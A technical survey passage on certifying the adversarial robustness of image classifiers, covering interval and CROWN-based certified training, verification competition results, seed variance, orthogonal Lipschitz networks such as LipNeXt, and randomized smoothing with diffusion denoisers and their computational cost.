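CROWN's bounds are usually much tighter than intervals, but Kaulen and colleagues note that the best current training results come from interval-based methods. De Palma and colleagues, citing Lee and colleagues (2021) and Jovanović and colleagues (2022), attribute this to optimisation becoming harder as the bounds get tighter. Tightness describes how good a bound is for one setting of the weights, but gradient descent also requires the bound to change predictably as the weights move. Continuity and sensitivity are two properties proposed to explain the difference in training results.

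The two-neuron network from the previous discussion of bounds shows that CROWN's bounds can be discontinuous. Both of its sums range from −2 to 2. CROWN's default rule sets the slope of the lower line to 1 when u ≥ |l|, which gives a lower bound of −2 on the output. Subtracting 0.01 from both sums changes their ranges to −2.01 to 1.99, so the rule sets the slope to 0 and the lower bound jumps to 0. The bound changes by 2, although the network's output changes by at most 0.02. A gradient computed on either side of the jump doesn't reflect it. The interval bounds barely change, from [0, 4] to [0, 3.98]. Optimising the slopes, as α-CROWN does, would remove the jump but require many extra passes for every training image.

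Sensitivity is how sharply the bound changes with the weights. If all weights but one are fixed, an interval bound is a piecewise linear function of the remaining weight. A CROWN bound contains ratios such as u/(u − l), where u and l depend on the weights of all earlier layers, and it multiplies these ratios across layers. The bound can therefore curve so strongly that its gradient predicts its change well only for very small steps.

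However, plain intervals are not always best for training. CROWN-IBP uses intervals for the hidden layers and a single backward CROWN pass for the output, so its bounds are usually tighter. After careful tuning by Kaulen and colleagues, it clearly outperformed IBP on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, with one setting reaching 76.3% clean and 60.9% certified accuracy, against 71.4% and 55.5% for IBP. At 8/255, IBP had slightly higher certified accuracy, 35.4% against 34.4%. The best settings for CROWN-IBP also relied almost entirely on intervals by the end of training at 8/255, but kept more weight on the linear bounds at 2/255. The problems with continuity and sensitivity may be worse at 8/255 because a larger ball leaves more neurons undecided.

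Interval losses cause a separate problem in deep networks because the bounds can become enormous. Suppose L_adv is 1 and L_ver is a million. With α = 0.01, the MTL-IBP loss is about 10,000, nearly all of it from the intervals. If α is small enough to prevent this, the loss is almost the same as L_adv, and training no longer makes the network verifiable. Mixing the logarithms of the two losses instead, with α = 0.01, would give a loss of 1.15. *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness* (2024) reports both problems with MTL-IBP on a toy network. In a training setup without the usual measures to keep intervals small, MTL-IBP achieved almost no certified accuracy through intervals on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, while the version that mixes logarithms reached almost 20%.

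### What the trained networks achieve

The 2026 verification competition included a benchmark called Challenging Certified Training, made up of six networks trained with MTL-IBP. The table, from the competition report by Ladner and colleagues, gives the results on 10,000 test images per network. α,β-CROWN had up to 1,000 seconds per image. CNN-7 is a seven-layer convolutional network, the usual architecture in this field, and Tiny ImageNet is a set of 64 × 64 photographs in 200 classes.

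| Data and l-infinity radius | Network | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CNN-7 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 658 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 85.37% | 60.28% | 1,433 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CNN-7 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 134 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 57.74% | 34.60% | 132 |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | CNN-7 | 41.21% | 27.81% | 236 |
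| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 41.89% | 28.35% | 401 |

The 2,994 timeouts make up 5% of the 60,000 queries and used more than 830 hours without producing an answer. They also make it hard to compare networks. At 2/255, the wide network has the lower certified accuracy, but if every image that timed out were robust, its robust accuracy would be 74.6%, compared with at most 72.6% for the ordinary CNN-7. The wide network may therefore be more robust but harder to verify. At 8/255 there are few timeouts, so the low certified accuracy is mostly due to the networks themselves. A robot using the 8/255 CNN-7 would misclassify more than four in ten clean images and have a proof of robustness for about one in three.

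Progress since 2018 has been much greater at a radius of 2/255 than at 8/255. At 2/255, certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 has risen from 50% to 66%, and clean accuracy from 70% to almost 84%. At 8/255, certified accuracy has risen only from 32% to 35.5%, although clean accuracy has risen by almost eight points. Kaulen and colleagues found a similar pattern when they automatically tuned IBP, CROWN-IBP, SABR and MTL-IBP and compared them across the full range of trade-offs between clean and certified accuracy. At 2/255, SABR generally had the best clean accuracy and MTL-IBP had slightly better certified accuracy. At 8/255, all four performed similarly, and plain IBP was among the best when clean accuracy had priority. Much of the reported progress at that radius came from comparing well-tuned new methods with badly tuned old ones.

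The published numbers are also somewhat too high, because researchers in this field commonly choose their training settings using test-set results. Kaulen and colleagues did the same in their main comparison to match earlier work. When they instead chose the settings on a held-out fifth of the training images, the trade-offs at 2/255 were worse for every method. A network in use will therefore probably perform worse than the published numbers, even on images of the same kind.

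### Variation between random seeds

Training starts from random weights and processes the images in random order, so two runs with the same settings produce different networks. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, measured how much this affects certificates. On MNIST, they trained ten small residual networks that differed only in the random seed, and stopped each run when test accuracy reached 99.4%. They did the same on a NASA dataset, where the network decides whether an image of the Martian surface contains frost, but stopped at 84%. They then used α,β-CROWN to try to certify the first 100 test images for each network, with a limit of five minutes per query.

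| Dataset | l-infinity radius | Mean share certified | Standard deviation between seeds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST | 0.006 | 81.6% | 22.3 points |
| MNIST | 0.007 | 54.3% | 28.9 points |
| MNIST | 0.008 | 22.3% | 20.5 points |
| Mars frost | 0.0003 | 77.3% | 6.0 points |
| Mars frost | 0.0006 | 62.1% | 5.9 points |
| Mars frost | 0.0009 | 39.1% | 11.8 points |

The accuracies of the MNIST networks had a standard deviation of only 0.057 points, so an engineer could not have told from test accuracy that some were far harder to certify than others. Le and Cao also split the 100 images into halves to check whether seeds that gave easier-to-certify networks on one half did so on the other. On MNIST they did, with correlations of at least 0.966 between the halves. On the Mars images the correlation ranged from 0.31 to 0.83, depending on the radius.

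The MNIST result is too large to be a sampling accident, but the Mars result is less clear. Even if all ten networks were equally certifiable overall, chance differences in which of the 100 images each can certify could produce a standard deviation of up to about 5 points. This would account for much of the spread at most radii and explain the weak correlations.

Le and Cao compare their standard deviations with the gains claimed in 11 papers on certified robustness. Each paper's largest gain was between 2 and 10 points, and none gave confidence intervals. The complaint is fair, but the comparison is imperfect because Le and Cao trained their networks with ordinary cross-entropy, while the papers mostly concern networks trained for certification. They also used tiny radii (about two grey levels at most for MNIST and under a quarter of a level for Mars). On MNIST, the certified share falls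 sharply from most images to few at these radii, so a small difference between networks changes the count a lot.

There is some indirect evidence that certified training is more stable. When Kaulen and colleagues retrained published IBP and MTL-IBP configurations with their own software, the accuracy certified by fast methods differed from the original reports by 0.4 to 2.3 points. These differences are far smaller than 29 points, but as large as many of the differences between methods. It is therefore sensible for an engineer to train several networks, select one using a validation set, and certify it on images that were not used to select it.

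### Certificates from a Lipschitz constant

All the methods so far compute new bounds for every image. A network with a known Lipschitz constant needs only its ordinary output. Let f map an image to its list of class scores, and suppose that

$$\|f(x') - f(x)\|_2 \le K\,\|x' - x\|_2 \quad \text{for all images } x \text{ and } x'.$$

The margin of the true class over class k is f_y − fₖ, which is the dot product of the score list with a vector that has 1 in position y, −1 in position k and 0 elsewhere. That vector has length √2. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a dot product is at most the product of the two lengths, so

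$$|m_k(x') - m_k(x)| \le \sqrt{2}\,\|f(x') - f(x)\|_2 \le \sqrt{2}\,K\,\|x' - x\|_2.$$

If m is the smallest margin at x, the label can't change as long as the right-hand side stays below m. The certified l2 radius is therefore

$$r = \frac{m}{\sqrt{2}\,K}.$$

The factor √2 appears because one change to the image can lower the score of the true class and raise a rival's at the same time. With a margin of m = 0.5 and K = 1, the radius is 0.354. Multiplying all scores by ten would not change the radius, since it would multiply both m and K by ten.

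To find K for a whole network, one usually multiplies the constants of its layers. The constant of a linear layer is its spectral norm, the largest factor by which its matrix stretches any vector, and the constant of ReLU is 1. Two layers with norms 3 and 4 give K = 12, and the radius for the same margin of 0.5 falls to 0.029.

The product can be far too large. Suppose the layer with norm 3 stretches horizontal changes by 3 and leaves vertical ones alone, while the layer with norm 4 stretches vertical changes by 4 and leaves horizontal ones alone. Together they stretch no change by more than a factor of 4, so the true radius (ignoring the activation between the layers) is at least 0.088, three times what the product gives. The product is exact only if the directions that one layer stretches most are also those that the next layer stretches most, which is unlikely by chance across dozens of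 layers.

Orthogonal layers avoid the problem because they preserve the length of every vector. A matrix Q is orthogonal if QᵀQ is the identity matrix, so ‖Qv‖² = vᵀQᵀQv = ‖v‖². Each layer stretches all directions equally, so the layers cannot have misaligned directions of greatest stretch. A stack of orthogonal matrices therefore has a Lipschitz constant of exactly 1, which equals the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants.

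The activation function matters too. ReLU stays within the Lipschitz constant of 1, but it turns all negative values into zero and so erases the differences between them. This makes the network less responsive than the constant allows, which reduces the margin. The absolute value has the same constant and preserves differences between values of the same sign, so designers of these networks prefer it or MinMax, an activation that sorts values in pairs.

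### LipNeXt

For years, orthogonal layers required too much computation for large networks. Most methods built each orthogonal matrix from unconstrained parameters using a formula such as the Cayley transform, which requires a matrix inverse, and they had to repeat this throughout training. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, January 2026) presents a design that removes much of this computation and has up to two billion parameters. Most earlier networks of this kind had 32 million or fewer.

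LipNeXt updates the orthogonal matrices directly. These matrices form a curved surface, or manifold, in the space of all matrices, and an ordinary gradient step would leave it. LipNeXt keeps only the part of the gradient that runs along the surface and uses it to build a skew-symmetric matrix A (Aᵀ = −A). It then multiplies the current matrix by the matrix exponential of A, which is always orthogonal, so the product is too. In two dimensions, A contains a single angle and its exponential is a rotation by that angle, so each update rotates the matrix slightly.

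The exponential is slow to compute exactly, but the steps in a large network are small, so LipNeXt approximates it with I + A + A²/2 for the smallest steps and adds further terms for larger ones. For a two-dimensional rotation, the largest step that uses this formula lengthens a vector by about two parts in ten million. Over 10,000 such steps, the error would add up to about 0.2%. The certificate assumes a Lipschitz constant of 1, so at the end of each epoch the method replaces every matrix with the nearest orthogonal one.

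Image networks also need a way to combine neighbouring pixels, usually a convolution. Hu and colleagues proved that a convolution on a single channel, with edges that wrap around, preserves all distances only if its kernel has exactly one non-zero entry, equal to 1 or −1. Such a convolution can only shift the image and possibly flip its sign. An averaging kernel, for example, would turn a fine checkerboard into uniform grey. LipNeXt therefore uses plain shifts. Each block shifts a quarter of the channels by one position, split evenly between up, down, left and right. Orthogonal matrices mix the channels before and after the shift. Without the shifts, clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 drops from 85.0% to 62.2%. Shifting all the channels gives 79.0%, possibly because the network then loses information about position.

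These simpler operations make LipNeXt fast to train for its size. On eight H100 GPUs, one epoch on ImageNet (about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes) takes 8.9 minutes for a LipNeXt with one billion parameters and 10.5 minutes for BRONet, an orthogonal convolutional network from 2025 with 86 million parameters. The next table compares their accuracy with that of LiResNet, an older design that uses a training penalty to limit its Lipschitz constant. Hu and colleagues trained a separate LipNeXt for each radius.

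| Network | Parameters | Clean / certified, l2 radius 36/255 | Clean / certified, l2 radius 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LiResNet | 51 million | 45.6% / 35.0% | 18.8% / 14.2% |
| BRONet | 86 million | 49.3% / 37.6% | |
| BRONet with synthetic images | 86 million | 52.3% / 40.7% | |
| LipNeXt | 1 billion | 55.9% / 40.3% | 40.2% / 21.1% |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | 57.0% / 41.2% | 41.0% / 22.4% |

At radius 1, LipNeXt's certified accuracy is about eight points higher than LiResNet's and its clean accuracy is more than twice as high, although LiResNet is much smaller. At radius 36/255, the best LipNeXt leads a BRONet by only half a point. That BRONet is less than a twentieth of its size and was also trained on synthetic images. A gap that small could come from the random seed.

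### What the l2 radii look like

These radii are very small for a full-sized photograph. An image of 224 × 224 pixels in three colours has 150,528 values. If a disturbance of l2 size 36/255 is spread evenly, each value changes by 0.09 grey levels, which is too small to store in an ordinary 8-bit image. At radius 1, each value changes by 0.66 levels, so brightening the whole image by one grey level falls outside even the radius-1 ball.

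Changes concentrated in a small area can be visible. The ball of radius 36/255 includes a change of 36 levels in one colour of one pixel. Radius 1 allows a patch of 10 × 10 pixels to brighten by almost 15 levels in all three colours, which looks like a faint smudge. A slight camera movement can turn one pixel at the edge of a runway from dark asphalt to white paint. If each colour rises by 150 levels, the l2 distance is 1.02, which exceeds the largest radius in the table.

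### Can scale or data recover the lost accuracy?

Ordinary ImageNet classifiers label well over 80% of clean images correctly. Even the largest LipNeXt has a certified accuracy more than 20 points lower than that at a radius of 36/255, and about 40 points lower at a radius of 1. Geometry alone doesn't seem to require this loss. Two images with different labels can both have a certified radius of 1 if they are at least 2 apart, and photographs whose values differ by 50 levels throughout are about 76 apart. Existing networks may be too limited to make use of that distance, which fits Hu and colleagues' observation that Lipschitz networks often can't fit even their training data.

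If so, larger networks should help, and they do. In tests with 400 ImageNet classes at radius 1, Hu and colleagues widened a 32-block network from 1,024 to 4,096 channels, which multiplies the number of parameters by about 16. Clean accuracy rose from 40.5% to 51.7% and certified accuracy from 22.9% to 30.0%, with no sign of levelling off. Extra depth helped less. Going from 32 to 128 blocks at a width of 2,048 added 1.7 points of clean accuracy and 0.6 points of certified accuracy. On the full ImageNet, doubling the parameters from one to two billion added about one point to each measure. At that rate, closing the gap through scale alone would take many more doublings.

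On small datasets, enlarging a network can reduce its certified accuracy. When Hu and colleagues enlarged LipNeXt from 64 to 256 million parameters on CIFAR-10, clean accuracy rose from 81.5% to 85.0%, but certified accuracy at an l2 radius of 108/255 fell from 45.9% to 43.3%. They attribute this to robust overfitting, in which a network learns margins around its training images that don't carry over to new ones. More data counteracts it. With extra training images generated by a diffusion model, the 256-million-parameter network reached 88.2% clean accuracy and 54.9% certified accuracy at the same radius. Doubling its size then added 4.5 points of clean accuracy but only 0.9 points of certified accuracy.

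BRONet gives a cleaner comparison because its size stayed the same. The synthetic images raised its certified accuracy at 108/255 from 42.5% to 54.5%, and its clean accuracy from 81.6% to 87.2%. On ImageNet, which has far more real images, they added about three points to both clean accuracy and certified accuracy at 36/255. Extra data therefore helps most where real images are scarce, as they usually are for a specialised robot. It is uncertain whether synthetic images would help a runway classifier as much, because a generator adds useful variety only if it reproduces the views and weather the aircraft will meet.

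Interval-trained networks have gained less from size so far. In the competition benchmark, widening CNN-7 added 0.6 to 1.8 points of clean accuracy, while certified accuracy rose slightly on Tiny ImageNet and fell at both CIFAR-10 radii. At 2/255, the fall may be due to verifier timeouts. At 8/255, timeouts also make it unclear which network is more robust, but they were so few that the extra width can have added at most about 0.4 points of robust accuracy.

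## What does certification by random sampling guarantee?

Certified training and Lipschitz layers make a network easy to check by restricting it, which lowers its accuracy. Randomized smoothing works with any network. It adds random noise to many copies of an image, runs the network on each copy and takes a vote. This voting procedure is a new classifier, which an engineer can certify by running the network, without access to its weights.

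### The smoothed classifier

Take any classifier f as the base network. The smoothed classifier g returns the class that f is most likely to output when Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ changes every pixel value independently:

$$g(x) = \arg\max_{c}\; P\big(f(x+\varepsilon) = c\big), \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I).$$

Earlier work had already proved that g is robust, but with radii that were too small. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, found the formula that the field now uses. Suppose that f gives the top class to noisy copies of x with probability at least p, and that p is above one half. Then g returns that class for every image whose l2 distance from x is less than

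$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p).$$

Here Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, so a share p of the distribution lies below the point Φ⁻¹(p) standard deviations above the mean. For p = 0.977, Φ⁻¹(p) is 2. If the runway classifier outputs "runway" for 97.7% of noisy copies at σ = 0.5, the certified radius is 0.5 × 2 = 1.0.

The noise is far larger than the disturbances the certificate covers. On a 224 × 224 colour image, noise with σ = 0.5 has an l2 length of about 194.

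### Why the radius holds

Suppose there are two classes and one fixed disturbance δ. The noisy copies of x form a Gaussian cloud around x, and the noisy copies of x + δ form the same cloud shifted by δ. We know only that the base network f gives the top class, A, to at least a share p of the first cloud. In the proof, we look for the network that meets this condition and gives A to the smallest possible share of the second cloud.

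At any point z, the density of the second cloud divided by that of the first is

$$\exp\!\left(\frac{\delta \cdot (z-x)}{\sigma^2} - \frac{\|\delta\|_2^2}{2\sigma^2}\right),$$

which depends only on how far z lies in the direction of δ. The worst base network therefore gives A to the points where this ratio is lowest, until they make up a share p of the first cloud. This is the Neyman–Pearson lemma from the theory of statistical tests, which *UniCR* (2022) also sets out in terms of density ratios. The points lie on one side of a flat boundary, perpendicular to δ and at a distance of σΦ⁻¹(p) from x.

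Shifting the cloud by δ moves its centre straight towards that boundary and reduces the share of A to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ). This share stays above one half until the centre reaches the boundary at ‖δ‖ = σΦ⁻¹(p). Any other base network that meets the condition gives A at least as large a share.

Cohen and colleagues also proved that the radius is tight, but in a narrower sense than the one used so far. For any disturbance longer than R, some base network matches everything known about f, yet its vote changes under that disturbance. So no one can prove a larger radius from p alone. For the robot's own network, the nearest image that changes the vote may be much further away than R. The radius is exact if the network's decision boundary is flat.

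More information about the network can give a larger radius. If the runner-up class has probability at most q, *Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing* (2022) gives the radius as

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \Phi^{-1}(q)\right).$$

With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.6, the simpler formula gives a radius of 0.13. If the other 40% is spread so that no class has more than 10%, the formula that uses q gives 0.38. For a runway classifier with two classes, both formulas give the same radius because q is always 1 − p.

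### From the theorem to a procedure

No one can compute p exactly for a deep network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it by sampling:

1. Run the base network on a small number of noisy copies, typically 100, and pick the class with the most votes.
2. Run it on a larger, fresh set of N noisy copies and count the votes for that class.
3. Compute a lower bound on p that is correct with probability at least 1 − α, where α is the failure probability.
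4. If the bound is above one half, return the class and the radius. Otherwise, abstain.

The second set of samples has to be fresh because the class that wins a vote was probably helped a little by chance, so reusing the same samples would overestimate p.

The third step uses the Clopper–Pearson bound, which is the value of p at which k or more votes out of N would occur with probability exactly α. If all N samples agree, that probability is p^N, so the bound is α^(1/N). With σ = 0.5 and α = 0.001, 1,000 agreeing samples give a bound of 0.9931. Φ⁻¹ of that is 2.46, so the radius is 1.23. With 100,000 agreeing samples, the bound is 0.99993 and the radius is 1.91. The number of samples limits the certified radius to these values even if the base network is perfectly stable and its true radius has no limit.

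| Share of votes for the top class | Radius with 1,000 samples | Radius with 100,000 samples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 1.23 | 1.91 |
| 99% | 0.99 | 1.15 |
| 80% | 0.35 | 0.41 |
| 60% | 0.06 | 0.12 |

Once the votes are clearly split, extra samples add little to the certified radius in absolute terms, because the network limits it. Even when the votes are unanimous, the number of samples caps the radius. With 10,000 samples and σ = 0.5, no image can get a certified radius above 1.60, however robust the classifier is.

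### What the 99.9% covers

At α = 0.001, the procedure has a probability of at least 0.999 of either abstaining or returning a radius within which g keeps its label. Over 10,000 images, that allows up to ten false certificates on average. Hu and colleagues, whose LipNeXt is a competing deterministic method, argue that even this rate makes smoothing unsuitable for security-critical uses that need absolute guarantees, and that lowering it takes significantly more samples.

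The failure rate can be cut sharply by accepting a slightly smaller radius or taking more samples. Setting α to 10⁻⁷ for each of 10,000 certificates gives 99.9% confidence that all of them are correct. When 100,000 samples agree, this reduces the radius from 1.91 to 1.80. Keeping the radius at 1.91 would take about 233,000 samples, which is 2.3 times as many for a failure rate 10,000 times lower. The failure rate never reaches zero, but deterministic verifiers can also issue false certificates because of rounding errors.

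Hu and colleagues also object that smoothing needs thousands to tens of thousands of network passes per image. The number depends heavily on the radius the specification requires. To prove a radius of 0.5 at σ = 0.5, the lower bound on p must exceed 0.841, and 40 agreeing samples are enough. A radius of 1.5 takes about 5,100. The procedure can adapt the sample size to the image, for instance by using the first 100 votes to choose the size of the fresh set. Sampling until the bound looks good enough would be unsound, because each check is another chance to be misled by a lucky run of votes. Dividing α among a planned number of checks fixes this.

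The certificate applies only to g, so the deployed robot has to add the noise and take the vote too. If an engineer saves time by running the base network once on the plain camera image, the robot loses the guarantee, and the network may change its label well inside the certified radius.

### When the classifier abstains

Even then, the robot only approximates g, because computing it exactly by sampling would take infinitely many samples. It takes a vote over a finite number of samples and abstains unless the winner's lead over the runner-up is too large to be likely by chance. With 100 samples, α = 0.001 and two classes, the winner needs at least 67 votes. In Cohen and colleagues' tests on ImageNet at σ = 0.25, the classifier abstained on 12% of images with 100 samples, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000.

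These rates are for undisturbed images. A disturbance inside the certified radius can't change the label of g, but it can bring the vote close to a tie. Suppose f labels 99% of noisy copies correctly at σ = 0.5, so the true radius is 1.16. At a distance of 1.1, the theorem guarantees only that the correct class keeps 55% of the probability. With that share, a vote of 100 copies would abstain about 99% of the time. Abstentions fall below 1% only if the correct class has a share of about 77%, which the theorem guarantees only up to a distance of 0.79. With 10,000 copies in the vote, that distance rises to 1.13. Cohen and colleagues note that one could certify this smaller radius, within which the leading class keeps a set margin. For a robot, the smaller radius is arguably more relevant.

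The effect of an abstention depends on how the rest of the system handles it. A landing aid can treat it as "runway not visible" and advise the pilot to break off the approach, and a delivery robot can stop. Both responses are safe in most situations, but an attacker who can't make the network give a wrong label could still cause abstentions that keep the aircraft from landing or the robot from moving. Treating an abstention as "no obstacle" would defeat the purpose of the certificate.

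### Removing the noise first

The theorem assumes nothing about f, but the radius is useless if f can't recognise noisy images. At σ = 0.5, the noise in each colour value has a standard deviation of about 127 grey levels, and an ordinary classifier fails on such images. Cohen and colleagues trained their base network on noisy images. Denoised smoothing, which other researchers introduced in 2020, puts a denoiser in front of an ordinary classifier. The same certificate applies because the denoiser and the classifier together form one base network.

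Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, used a diffusion model as the denoiser. Diffusion models generate images by removing noise step by step, and they learn to do so from training images of the form

$$x_t = \sqrt{a_t}\,x + \sqrt{1-a_t}\;\varepsilon, \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I),$$

where a_t falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as the step number t rises. Dividing by √a_t leaves the image x plus noise of variance (1 − a_t)/a_t. The method picks the step at which this variance equals σ², multiplies the noisy image by √a_t and runs the denoiser. The diffusion model uses pixel values from −1 to 1, so σ = 0.5 becomes 1 on its scale, and the matching step is the one with a_t = 1/2.

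A diffusion model normally takes hundreds of steps to produce an image. Carlini and colleagues found that classifiers were more accurate when the model ran only one step per noisy copy. Their explanation is that the first step has all the available information about the image, and each later step adds a little fresh noise, which can only destroy some of that information. Using a single step also saves a lot of computation, since every certificate needs thousands of copies.

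They didn't retrain either model. The classifier's ordinary accuracy on ImageNet was 88.6%. With smoothing, the pair reached a certified accuracy of 71.1% at an l2 radius of 0.5, 14 percentage points above the previous best. At radius 1, the pair's certified accuracy was 54.3% and its clean accuracy was 77.1%. The largest LipNeXt reaches only 22.4% certified and 41.0% clean accuracy, so a deterministic guarantee still comes with much lower accuracy at this scale. At radius 3, diffusion denoising certified only 13.1%, less than several methods that had trained the network on noisy images.

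### Results from 2025

*Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues, 2025) shows that a single denoising step leaves an error in the image equal to σ times the error in the estimated noise. At high σ, the classifier therefore receives images unlike those it was trained on, a problem known as covariate shift. Carlini and colleagues had already fine-tuned their classifier on denoised images with random noise in their CIFAR-10 tests. Hedayatnia and colleagues first change the random noise by one gradient step to raise the classifier's loss, then train the classifier on the denoised result, so that it learns from errors that are harder for it to handle.

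The table shows certified accuracy on ImageNet at five l2 radii. Each entry uses the best of the noise levels tested, which were 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0 in the first two rows and 0.5 and 1.0 in the others.

| Method | Test images | Samples per image | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cohen and colleagues, 2019 | 500 | 100,000 | 49% | 37% | 29% | 19% | 12% |
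| Carlini and colleagues, 2022 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 71.1% | 54.3% | 38.1% | 29.5% | 13.1% |
| Diffusion denoising with fine-tuning, 2025 rerun | 100 | 10,000 | 68% | 59% | 49% | 39% | 22% |
| Hedayatnia and colleagues, 2025 | 100 | 10,000 | 74% | 64% | 56% | 40% | 29% |

The last two rows are the fair comparison because they use the same classifier, which is smaller than the one from 2022. The new training does better at every radius, and the gain is probably real, but its size is uncertain because there are only 100 test images. The standard error of a single entry such as 64% is about five points, and the results at different radii come from the same images, so they are not independent confirmations.

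The 56% at radius 1.5 is hard to achieve because, with 10,000 samples at σ = 0.5, an image gets that radius only if at most three of its noisy copies receive a different label.

*Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (Shpilevskiy, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) changes how noise is used. The method starts from pure noise and denoises it in 20 steps, pulling the intermediate image slightly towards the camera image at each step. Each pull reveals a little about the camera image, blurred by fresh noise. The proof adds up these amounts with tools from differential privacy, a theory of how much a randomised output reveals about its input. For example, four copies of an image, each with independent noise of standard deviation 1, reveal as much as one copy with noise of standard deviation 0.5, because 4 × 1/1² = 1/0.5². The pulls stop when the total reaches what a single copy with noise σ would reveal,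 so the usual formula for the radius still applies.

They tested 250 ImageNet images and reported certified accuracy only at radius 0, which is the share of images that the classifier labels correctly without abstaining. The one-step method did slightly better at σ = 1.0, with 62.0% against 60.4%. The adaptive method with five votes did better at σ = 1.5, with 46.8% against 38.4%, and at σ = 2.0, with 32.0% against 26.8%. However, DensePure, an older method that also takes many steps and five votes but doesn't adapt to the image, reached 45.6% and 31.2% at these two noise levels. Adaptation therefore accounts for three more correct images at σ = 1.5 and two more at σ = 2.0.

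### One noise level or several?

A larger σ multiplies the radius but hides more of the image, so p falls. The best σ differs from image to image, but picking it separately for each image would break the proof, because a disturbed image might get a different σ and therefore a different classifier from the one certified.

In *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025) prove that the certificate remains valid if σ is constant within the certified ball. They use a second smoothed network to choose σ and certify that choice the same way they certify a label. The final radius is the smaller of the radii certified for σ and for the label, and the total failure probability is the sum of the two failure probabilities. The extra network increases computation by about 60%. The table shows their ImageNet results with 10,000 samples per image and a total failure probability of 0.001.

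| Noise level | Radius 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed, σ = 0.5 | 74.4% | 64.4% | 52.4% | 34.8% | 0% |
| Fixed, σ = 1.0 | 56.0% | 47.8% | 37.4% | 29.4% | 24.0% |
| Chosen per image, fine-tuned | 74.0% | 60.6% | 48.0% | 33.6% | 17.0% |

The value at radius 2 is zero because that radius exceeds the ceiling of 1.60. Sun and colleagues report relative gains of 8.6%, 17.1% and 9.1% at radii 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5 over an earlier method that also varied the noise. At every radius in the table, however, one of the fixed levels does better than the adaptive choice, even without fine-tuning. If a robot's specification states the radius, the engineer can pick the fixed σ that suits it. Choosing σ per image makes more sense when one classifier has to handle both small and large radii.

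### High-resolution images

The l-infinity radius that follows from R is R/√n, where n is the number of pixel values, although the formula for R itself doesn't contain n. The radius of 1.91 from 100,000 agreeing samples becomes 1.3 grey levels for a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels and 0.5 levels for a greyscale image of 1024 × 1024 pixels. The second value is less than the smallest change that an 8-bit camera can record.

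Cohen and colleagues proved that, with Gaussian noise, the disturbances one can certify from the class probabilities alone are exactly those in the l2 ball. Certifying changes of up to 8 grey levels at every pixel of the colour image would take an l2 radius of about 12.2. Even if all 100,000 samples agreed, σ would have to be about 3.2, more than three times the range from black to white.

Cohen and colleagues reply that higher-resolution images tolerate more noise. Averaging blocks of 4 × 4 pixels turns a 224 × 224 image into a 56 × 56 one and divides the standard deviation of the noise by four. The larger image can therefore take four times the noise and stay as legible, so its l2 radius is four times as large. Since √n also grows by a factor of four, the l-infinity radius, which measures the certificate in grey levels, stays the same. The argument fails if the extra pixels come from a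 wider field of view instead of a sharper picture of the same scene. The runway then covers as many pixels as before and tolerates no more noise, while √n still grows, so the l-infinity radius shrinks.

Other noise distributions give guarantees in other norms. Laplace noise, for example, works for the l1 norm, which adds up the absolute changes of all pixels. Cohen and colleagues expected further distributions to work for other norms, and later researchers did extend smoothing in this direction. One of the papers that Sun and colleagues cite on these extensions has "curse of dimensionality" in its title, which suggests that changing the noise does not easily solve the problems with large images.

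Li's thesis develops the double-sampling method mentioned above. In it, he rejects the common belief that certification without access to the weights is "intrinsically loose", and claims to provide a theoretical basis for applying such certification to high-dimensional data. His position is compatible with the tightness theorem, which limits only what one can prove from the class probabilities under a single noise distribution.

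For many robots, it may be better to randomize the camera pose than to add noise to pixels. The same reasoning applies, and a median can replace the vote when the output is a bounding box (see later sections).

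## How much computation does certified accuracy cost?

Computing one certificate can take anywhere from a single run of the network to several minutes. The published timings come from different networks and machines, so they can be compared only by order of magnitude.

Das, Ugare and colleagues (2026) timed bound propagation on twelve small MNIST and CIFAR-10 classifiers, with 750,000 queries each, in *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks*. Bound propagation with intervals or zonotopes averaged 4 to 12 milliseconds per query on an NVIDIA A100, a data-centre GPU. Branch and bound repeats this kind of calculation many times, splitting a query into cases until a bound proves each one or it finds a counterexample. In Chiu and colleagues' tests on a CIFAR-10 network, the two methods that split cases averaged 49 and 123 seconds per image.

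Smoothing is slow for large images. Ugare, Suresh and colleagues (*Incremental Randomized Smoothing Certification*, 2023) certified 500 ImageNet images with a 50-layer network whose weights were rounded to 8-bit integers. Their software could run such a network only on the CPU, which had 48 cores. The standard procedure took 28 hours (about 200 seconds per image) to reach an average certified radius of 0.875 and 54 hours (about 390 seconds per image) to reach 0.90. Nearly doubling the computation increased the average radius by only about 3%.

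A Lipschitz network needs only one ordinary pass per certificate, so nearly all the extra computation is in training. At the speeds Hu and colleagues report on eight H100 GPUs, training for 100 ImageNet epochs would take about 120 GPU-hours for the one-billion-parameter LipNeXt and about 240 for the two-billion-parameter version. LipNeXt also trains stably with 16-bit numbers, whereas LiResNet sometimes overflowed and needed 32-bit numbers.

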